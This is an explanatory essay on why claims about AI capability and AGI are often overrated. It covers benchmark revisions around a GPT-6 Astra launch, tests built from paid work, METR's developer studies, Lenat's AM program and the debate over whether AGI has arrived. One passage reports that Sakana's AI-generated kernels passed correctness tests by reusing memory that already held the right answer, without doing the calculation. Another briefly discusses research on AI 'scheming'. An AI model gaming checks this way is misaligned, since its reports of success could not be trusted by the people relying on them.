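OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of what the available models could do. It was considering restoring the 5.5 per cent figure for Sol, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

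Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, were less charitable. They told Forlini that a company can rerun evaluations under different conditions very quickly, and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also complained that the technical document published with Astra gave hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the change from 4.2 to 2 per cent was more than chance. Chance could just about explain a drop from 21 errors to 10 on a 500-item test, but not the same percentage change on a 5,000-item test.

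The revisions are only weak evidence that OpenAI picked its best runs. Several changes made Astra look better beside its rivals, but OpenAI later reversed some of them and also raised two of Anthropic's scores on a healthcare test. FrontierMath Tier 4 has only 43 problems, so even Fable 5.1's ten-point drop was a difference of about four problems. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the settings are still changing. He wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a figure.

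The launch post itself gives better evidence of selection, because it states that scores are "the maximum at any effort". A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and the published post gave 99.9. ARC Prize's runs with the Provider Adapter produced those scores at maximum and high reasoning effort respectively, so OpenAI may have replaced one run with a better one. The difference is trivial, and OpenAI disclosed the rule, but a score chosen this way is likely to fall a little when somebody repeats the test.

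### Tests made from paid work

Even an honestly reported average over thousands of trials measures only how well a system does on the test. To find out whether a system can do useful work, some testers have built benchmarks from tasks that people are paid to do.

OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, tests AI systems on work from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supply assignments from their own fields, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compare the system's result with a person's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professionals in 70.9 per cent of comparisons.

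Later results come from different versions of the test. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments, but outsiders can't easily check an internal test. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked well below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on it. TNW reports a fall of around 80 Elo points on what seems to be the same test. In the Elo rating system, which comes from chess, a gap of 80 points means that the older model's work should win about 61 per cent of comparisons. Yet Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that involve several applications, more than double Sol's 18.1 per cent. A builder who looked at only one of these tests would have been misled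 about whether the new model was better at office work.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced a test with a much lower starting score. Its 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and include 3D models, building plans, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The system receives the client's brief and files, and three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. It succeeds if most of them think its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

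At the launch in October 2025, the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking on 10 November with 41.3 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8.

With 240 projects, the uncertainty from sampling alone is about six percentage points either way for Fable 5.2. Its lead is real, but the next two systems differ by a single project, which is too little to rank them reliably. The organisers publish no confidence intervals for these scores. They report that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but judges agree easily when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted 3 per cent of projects at random would agree 94 per cent of the time. The best system now succeeds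 on two projects in five, so the organisers could learn more by measuring agreement again.

Part of the rise came from better test conditions. The first systems could spend up to $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each system had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The testers had also added a "critic", a separate AI agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. They found that without a critic, systems were too optimistic about their own work. Results under the new conditions are probably closer to what the models can do, but the 2.5 and 41.3 per cent figures come from different experiments.

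### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71 per cent of comparisons on GDPval, but its best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 per cent. Both tests compare a system's work with a professional's, so much of the gap must come from the projects themselves. Many GDPval assignments end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models produce easily. A freelance architecture project on the Remote Labor Index may require a floor plan and a 3D model that show the same house, and a client may reject the whole package if one file is missing. When Scale Labs analysed early failures on the index, it found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of them and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7 per cent.

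The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a person and found that systems did no worse on the longer ones. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours. Longer tasks do tend to be harder in software, but a builder cannot use a time horizon measured there to predict performance on freelance work in general.

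The choice of judge matters too. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the system's. It adjusted the judge until it matched the human verdicts on four older models, then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
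|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it had come from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model in the right software to notice, and today's agents are bad at using such software. The automated judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so a team could use it to compare versions of a system, but a team that used it to decide whether its system was good enough to sell would have overestimated the success rate by a factor of two or three.

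Both benchmarks leave out much ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve physical labour, talking to the client, or results that take months to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that a high score would not mean a system could do a whole profession's work.

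A success rate also leaves out the cost of finding the failures. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $50 and checking it costs $40. If the AI succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time, the client spends $90 on every project and still has to hire the freelancer for 58.7 per cent of them. The average cost is about $207 per project, which is more than hiring the freelancer from the start. At a success rate of 60 per cent, the average falls to $170. A modest improvement in reliability, or cheaper checking, can therefore turn a system that loses money into one that saves it.

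When nobody checks an AI system's work, other people may have to redo it. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, describes a survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory. Forty per cent said that in the past month they had received poor AI-generated work that somebody then had to redo. The survey relies on workers' own reports and predates the current models, but no benchmark score would include the time spent redoing such work.

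### Inside an actual workplace

A builder can avoid some of these gaps by giving the system real assignments from an organisation that knows what it needs. Epoch AI did this with six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on its own Capabilities Index. One research organisation's work is a narrow sample, and an employer's standard is partly a matter of taste, but the results were judged by the people who would have had to use them.

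Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

Two rejections are very little evidence about a success rate. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a system that succeeded 77 per cent of the time could still fail twice in a row. The original authors may also have been hard to please, because they had already answered the questions in their own way. The more useful result is that the agents did not fail because of the engineering. They would have passed a benchmark that required working code, but a researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

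Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied programmers who used AI, measuring output at several stages instead of relying on the programmers' impressions of their own speed. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

These figures need not conflict. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and the rest spent deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. A rise of 180 per cent means writing code 2.8 times as fast, which cuts the 36 hours to about 13 and the whole release to 77, so the team can release 30 per cent more often. Real teams probably divide their time differently, and some of the extra activity may have been code that nobody needed, but a large gain at one stage always produces a smaller gain overall if the other stages take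 as long as before. Downloads also depend on users, who do not have 30 per cent more time to try new software.

Counts of releases and downloads describe people and AI working together, so they cannot show how much the system could do alone. A slow approval process would also keep these counts low, however capable the system was. Changes in demand can further obscure how much work the system has taken over. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours of work. A client who can get a logo almost free may decide to pay a person for an animated version, and the freelancer's income would then rise even though the system had taken over the original job.

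## Why do builders overrate their own progress?

Counting finished software takes months, and most teams judge their system long before they have those figures. They have often spent years hoping it would work. A badly designed test can mislead them, but they can also mislead themselves without any test, for instance by giving part of the program a flattering name or forgetting how much they helped it.

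### Flattering names

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, accused his fellow AI researchers of using "wishful mnemonics", a mnemonic being a name that reminds a programmer what part of a program is for. He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what they still have to prove. Such a researcher may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) from Mitchell's paper on fallacies in AI). McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out part of understanding.

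He also made fun of the name of the General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a general system. He thought the name had caused needless excitement and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

Suppose a team building a diagnostic system writes a routine called "understand_patient", which searches a patient's words for 4,000 symptoms and records any it finds. A patient says her chest doesn't hurt, and the routine records chest pain. The team will probably call this a misunderstanding, as if the routine normally understood what patients said. If the routine were called G0034, somebody would be more likely to point out that it only looks for words and ignores "doesn't".

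Programmers need names they can remember, and a program full of names like G0034 would be hard to maintain. A name can also state an intention, just as engineers call a part "the brakes" before they know whether it will stop the car. The mistake is to treat the name as evidence that the program works as intended. McDermott argued from examples rather than an experiment, so his paper doesn't show how often programmers make this mistake.

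### Reading meaning into output

People can also read meaning into a program's output that isn't there. ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, searched each message for keywords and filled in a template. If a user typed "I am" followed by some other words, ELIZA could reply "How long have you been" and repeat those words. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can answer almost anything with a question without knowing much about the subject.

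Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, but after typing a few messages to it, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. The tendency to credit a computer with understanding because its words make sense is now called the ELIZA effect.

The inference is reasonable with people, since someone who replies sensibly has usually understood the question. People can resist the effect when they are trying to detect a machine. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, ELIZA was judged to be human in only 23 per cent of its games. But builders admiring a demonstration are not usually looking for faults in their own system.

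Weizenbaum was not fooled by ELIZA, because he had written its templates himself. The builders of a large language model are easier to fool, since nobody wrote its rules by hand or can simply read them off the finished network. They can still test it by changing what a message means while keeping its form. ELIZA could have answered "I am a teapot" with the same template as "I am unhappy". Appropriate responses to many such changes are much better evidence of understanding than one pleasant conversation.

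### What AM did

Flattering names and generous interpretation helped the reputation of AM, a program that seemed to do original mathematics. Lenat (1976) described how it worked in his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*. The program began with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It kept a list of possible tasks, with reasons for doing each one, and repeatedly chose the task with the best reasons. Some tasks led it to define new concepts.

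For example, one heuristic was that if a function's outputs can be ordered, the inputs that give extreme outputs are worth studying. If the function lists a number's divisors and the lists are ordered by length, the numbers with very short lists include the primes.

AM had no concept of number at first. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains how it got one. AM could check whether two lists were identical and whether they were the same size. A rule called CANONIZE produced a function that replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, which made any two lists of the same size identical. A list of three cats and a list of three chairs both became T, T, T. AM collected these lists in a class called "Bags-of-Ts", and Lenat renamed it "Numbers".

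In Haase's view, Lenat made the connection between the lists and numbers when he chose that name. The name fit, because joining a list of two Ts to a list of three gives a list of five, as in addition. AM went on to define multiplication and primes, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers as sums of primes. But the name suggests a broader ability than AM had. A person who had invented numbers could probably invent something else by similar reasoning, whereas AM used CANONIZE only once, because it recognised only a few simple ways of grouping lists and could not work on what it had just produced.

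Lenat also wrote that AM became "very excited" about a series of trivial results involving the empty set. In a footnote, he apologised for the anthropomorphism and explained that "excitement" meant that the best task on the list had a priority of at least 700 out of 1,000. This was much the same substitution that McDermott recommended that year, but Lenat made it only in the footnote.

### What Lenat claimed for AM

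In his 1977 conference paper *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat reported that his program AM rediscovered "hundreds of common concepts" in one hour. That year he won the Computers and Thought Award, a leading prize for young AI researchers.

The thesis's own evaluation is much less impressive, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim of hundreds of common concepts. Of the about 200 new concepts that AM defined, Lenat judged about 130 reasonable to explore and about two dozen significant, including those well known to mathematicians. Another 60 or 70 were "real losers", such as the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2. He also counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

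AM also had human help. Lenat wrote that his results came from "totally unguided runs", but on the same page he said that the best examples were fully developed only after a person had worked on them by hand. AM had produced the concepts but couldn't develop them well. Lenat also admitted that its heuristics came from mathematicians and were "like compiled hindsight", so they may have pointed AM towards results that mathematicians already knew.

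Lenat disclosed the help, but in a long thesis that few people would read to the end. The abstract of the 1977 paper does not mention it. This can happen without anyone lying, because people tend to keep the success and drop the qualifications each time they shorten a story.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM to illustrate a wider problem in AI research, impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear. Lenat had described a very simple procedure, in which AM took the top task from its list and tried to carry it out. Ritchie and Hanna found that some published rules depended on what AM had tried earlier, while others used undefined phrases such as "structurally similar". Procedures that Lenat had not explained might therefore have done much of the work. Lenat replied that his account of the basic procedure was accurate, but accepted that he had not described the rules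 in enough detail. He strongly agreed that AI researchers needed better standards of reporting.

### Lenat's second thoughts

By then, Lenat had changed his explanation of AM's success. After AM, he had built EURISKO, which was supposed to discover new heuristics as AM had discovered mathematical concepts. This proved much harder than he had expected and led him to reconsider why AM had worked. In the 1983 paper *EURISKO*, he concluded that AM had benefited from a close relationship between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language in which it represented its concepts. A small change to a short Lisp program for one mathematical idea often gave a program for another. When Lenat made similar changes to heuristics, the results were almost always useless.

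A year later, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that such programs discover. They gave much more importance to how a program represents its ideas. This reassessment was unusually frank because it credited the choice of language with some of what had looked like the program's own talent for discovery.

Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, noted that Lenat and his co-authors had by then given three explanations for AM's limits: it couldn't invent heuristics, it needed better representations, and it lacked common knowledge about the world. Nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations. Dietterich suspected that AM's ways of combining concepts produced so many interesting results that even a search without heuristics would have found them. He cited a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon,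 that had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by applying a set of operations by brute force.

Lenat did run some experiments. In one, he gave every concept the same initial value and found that AM got worse but still worked. He couldn't remove all the heuristics, because they also generated AM's tasks and it would have done nothing without them. His thesis suggested rewriting AM with a separate generator, so that somebody could compare its results with and without the heuristics and see how much they contributed.

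Outsiders had little chance to do it for him. According to White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, people at Stanford could get AM at the time, but Lenat later said he had kept no copy. The code turned up in public archives decades later.

### Two recent claims

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a graphics processor. Sakana claimed that its kernels could run common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard software library.

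Outside programmers tested the published kernels within about a day. One that Sakana had listed as 150 times faster was actually three times slower. Sakana's test was meant to check each kernel's answer against a correct one, but some kernels had reused memory that still contained the correct answer, so they passed without doing the calculation. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its timing test twice and got wildly different results, which should have made the team stop and think.

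Sakana acknowledged the error, strengthened its tests and revised its results. It later published a more robust benchmark and reported that its method still produced some kernels faster than PyTorch's, though without the spectacular gains it had first claimed. The company deserves some credit for publishing the code that let others find the mistake. But it apparently wasn't suspicious enough of a 150-fold improvement in software that specialists had already optimised.

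The second mistake, in October 2025, began with an ambiguous word. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of mathematical problems Paul Erdős left. Researchers at OpenAI reported using GPT-5 to find solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

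Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. On his site, "open" meant that he personally did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, clarified that the solutions were already in the literature.

GPT-5's work was still useful. The papers were hard to find, partly because mathematicians may describe the same problem in different words, and Bloom could now correct his site. Both the wrong claim and the right one used the phrase "found solutions", which can mean looking them up or working them out. Choosing the more exciting meaning was enough to make the claim false, even without exaggerating GPT-5's output. That would have been harder if the first announcement had said "found papers".

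### Developers who misjudged their own speed

These cases show how individual mistakes happened, but not how common such mistakes are, because people remember the embarrassing ones. METR ran a more systematic study in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used the programming tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

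| Forecast, estimate or result | Time with AI compared with time without it |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the study | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured effect is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time, but even the lower end is far from what the developers believed.

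On these figures, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. A developer who thought AI had saved 20 per cent must have imagined that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. Developers could time the work they did, but they never saw the same task done the other way. They may also have noticed that AI saved them effort and assumed that it also saved time. Most of them kept using Cursor after the study, which would make sense if they preferred easier work to faster work.

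The participants were judging AI tools they used, not systems they had built. But builders face the same difficulty when they estimate how much AI speeds up their own research, and they have more reason to want the estimate to be high.

The tools in that study are now old. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the original developers and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new recruits.

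Selection bias made these estimates hard to trust. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. It considered the data only weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and decided to redesign its experiments.

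If AI did save the original developers 18 per cent of their time in the follow-up, their 2025 estimate of 20 per cent would now be nearly right. But that estimate did not come from an accurate sense of their own speed. A team that wants to know whether AI is helping should still time some work without it.

### When a whole field shares the mistake

Colleagues can often correct one person's mistake, but this is harder when they all interpret evidence the same way. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared some recent AI research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

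Several groups once believed that apes had learned to use sign language. One famous piece of evidence was that a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or signed first about the water and then about the bird. We can't tell which from this anecdote, because nobody recorded how often she made two-sign combinations that meant nothing.

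Herbert Terrace, who led the project with Nim Chimpsky, at first thought Nim was making sentences. He changed his mind after studying the videotapes, which showed that Nim's teachers had often made the same signs just before he did. Nim's longest recorded utterance had 16 signs and was mostly a repeated request for an orange. The teachers had not noticed how much they were prompting him.

Training and enthusiasm also affected what observers saw. A deaf native signer who worked with the chimpanzee Washoe later complained that his hearing colleagues recorded many more signs than he did. If a research group regards people who see fewer signs as poor observers, its members will agree with one another even when they are wrong.

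Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals of their own. They say researchers rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and a clear theory, and too readily describe a model's behaviour in terms of human motives. Builders wouldn't want their systems to scheme, so hope alone can't explain the error; people also read too much into output when they fear what it might mean.

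The comparison doesn't show that any particular claim about AI is false. Terrace refuted his own claim by examining the tapes, and each claim about a machine needs similar examination. Scepticism can also go too far. In later tests, a bonobo called Kanzi responded correctly to 72 per cent of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, slightly more than a two-year-old child did. A researcher who had dismissed the whole subject after Nim would have missed this result, though it doesn't prove that Kanzi had human language.

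### Money and prestige

Builders have obvious reasons to exaggerate. A company may need investors and customers, a researcher may want a prize or a job, and both may want to announce a result before a rival does. But it is hard to show that these reasons caused a particular error.

Medicine has better evidence than AI on whether sponsorship biases results, because researchers can compare many similar studies with different sponsors. A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about 34 per cent more often than other studies. Even this doesn't prove that money distorted the results, since companies may choose to test their most promising products. No comparable collection of studies exists for claims about AGI.

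The developers in METR's study are evidence that people can be too optimistic without a financial motive. METR paid them by the hour, and they gained nothing by saying that AI had saved time. The economists and machine-learning experts had even less at stake in the developers' speed, and their forecasts were further from the result. Most ape-language researchers did not stand to get rich either, although their reputations depended on their animals' performance.

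Money and prestige may matter most in deciding which results people check. When OpenAI first audited SWE-bench Verified, it examined the problems its own model had not consistently solved. This was reasonable, because a faulty test is likely to make a problem look unusually hard, but the audit was unlikely to find problems that were too easy to pass. Sakana, by contrast, published a 150-fold improvement without checking it properly. A team that investigates disappointing results more thoroughly than pleasing ones will overrate its system, even if every investigation is honest.

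Builders don't always have an incentive to exaggerate. Aguilera Briones observed that OpenAI had financial reasons to delay announcing AGI as well as reasons to announce it. When a company sets its own goal and judges whether it has met it, outsiders can't tell why it chose to announce or delay.

### Overrating the present and underrating the future

A builder can exaggerate what a system does today and still underestimate what its successors will do next year. Only the first mistake can be checked now, because nobody has built the successors yet.

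Lenat's thesis reports how many common concepts AM had rediscovered, which is a claim about the present. It also contains a forecast. Lenat guessed that AM needed "only a few" more heuristics and concepts to get from arithmetic to abstract algebra by the same methods, but his work on EURISKO soon gave him reason to doubt this. The first-step fallacy encourages such forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the General Problem Solver's creators, made an even more optimistic one in 1965, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

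Recent forecasts of benchmark results have tended to be too cautious. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, to forecast several future results. By mid-2025, it could check four of the questions on AI. On average, the experts had given about a 25 per cent chance to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. For example, the experts had put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. In 2026, the institute again found that recent benchmark results had exceeded what the median expert expected.

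This is good evidence against the idea that people who know about AI always expect too much of it. It is weaker evidence about builders, because many of the forecasters did not work at AI companies. The four questions were also about the same fast-moving technology, so they were not independent tests of anyone's judgement. Benchmark scores can rise faster than useful ability, so a forecaster who underestimated the scores may have been more accurate about the work that systems could do.

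The Erdős problems show why a team should record the two kinds of judgement separately. The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems was false. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra solved a small share of the open conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*. People who rejected the claim about GPT-5 were right, but they would have been wrong to conclude that AI systems were nowhere near solving such problems.

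## Has any system already reached AGI?

OpenAI's mistaken announcement concerned ten results on Erdős problems, but others have made the much larger claim that a particular system is already AGI.

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early version of GPT-4. They had tested it on problems in fields such as mathematics, programming, medicine and law, and thought it could reasonably be considered an early but incomplete AGI. Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that AGI already existed in a Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared language models to the 1945 computer ENIAC, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but was already a general-purpose machine. Mitchell mentions both claims in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*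 when describing how common the term AGI had become.

### The case that AGI has arrived

In the Nature essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". This requires breadth (abilities in many fields) and depth (strong performance in those fields). They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can reason from clear cases. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic.

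Chen and colleagues compare the machine with an individual person, who also makes mistakes and knows little about most subjects. They do not require it to think as people do or to surpass them. Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
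- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two levels. They don't require the third for general intelligence, because hardly any people reach it.

Much of the essay answers objections. A post on a philosophy website, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and the comments below it quote several of the answers:

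| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Models make things up. | People have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently. |
| Models have no body. | We would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio. |
| Models don't set their own goals. | An oracle that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. |
| Models need far more examples than children do. | A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. |
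| Models have no model of the physical world. | Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. |

Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body anthropocentric, but Daniel Story pointed out in the comments that their own definition is based on what humans can do, and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. They could limit the definition to tasks that need no body, but they would then have to defend that limit.

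The chess answer holds only if intelligence means skill. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, so by his definition the master who took one year has shown more of it. The answer about false memories leaves out a practical difference that another commenter raised. A professor can usually say which of her answers are doubtful, and her doubts probably match her mistakes fairly well. If a model's errors come without such warning, a user has to check every answer.

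The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the more basic objection that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. A look-up table with a stored reply to every possible message could pass any typed test without being intelligent, although nobody could build one because it would be larger than the visible universe. He also compared judging a machine to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but a shopper who knew that many people made convincing imitations would have to look more closely.

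The comparison with fruit is more useful to someone building an AI system than the look-up table. GPT-5's uneven scores showed that a few good results are weaker evidence of a language model's other abilities than they would be of a person's.

### The case against

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is the longer version of a reply that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published in *Nature*. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse high benchmark scores with the robust, flexible competence that AGI originally meant. They cite a study of medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. Both results suggest that the models were relying on shortcuts.

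Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers. The researchers take this as a sign that similar answers can come from very different processes. A test can measure this difference in behaviour if it asks for confidence as well as answers.

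Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. This forecast depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. The studies they cite on how many workplace tasks AI can perform date from 2023, so they provide little evidence about the models Chen and colleagues had in mind.

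Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse others of redefining AGI, either as success on benchmarks or as the ability to do economically useful work. The charge about benchmarks is partly fair, since Legg and Hutter's definition and Goertzel's both emphasize handling new situations. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already included useful work.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Experiments could settle the part of this dispute that is about what the models can do. Testers can change a medical question slightly and see whether the model still gets it right. They can also compare a model's stated confidence with its errors, and count how many of a job's tasks it completes. Results may differ between models, so evidence about an older model can't settle a claim about a newer one.

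Other disagreements would remain even if both sides knew everything the models could do. Chen and colleagues do not require a system to have a body, set its own goals or learn from few examples, but some of their critics do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. No benchmark can show whether functionalism is true. Another reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), argues that Chen and colleagues' essay slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". A reader could accept that a model has some general intelligence and still deny that it is what AGI companies set out to build.

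The argument about reliability involves both how often a system fails, which is a fact, and how often it may fail and still count as AGI, which depends on the criterion. Chen and colleagues can point out that people make mistakes too, and their critics can reply that a worker who made these particular mistakes would be fired.

### What OpenAI said about Astra

The Nature essay was about language models in general. In September 2026, the debate shifted to one product, GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended its launch briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

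Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman had previously called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also said he personally thought "we're there". A few months earlier, according to R&D World, he had put himself at "70 to 80% there". Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

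Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, as Caporal reports in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*. But Huang had also said earlier in the year, before Astra's release, that AGI had been achieved. R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents would build a company like Nvidia. If he was still using that definition in September, his claim did not depend on Astra's release.

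OpenAI's written announcement was more cautious. It called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and said that it had saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench (which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks), with scores of 98 per cent or more. Goldstuck points out in *AI is now superior to humans* that the announcement did not declare Astra to be AGI. It also did not try to show that Astra met the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. GDPval was the most relevant test OpenAI had, although a good score would not have proved the claim and the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly.

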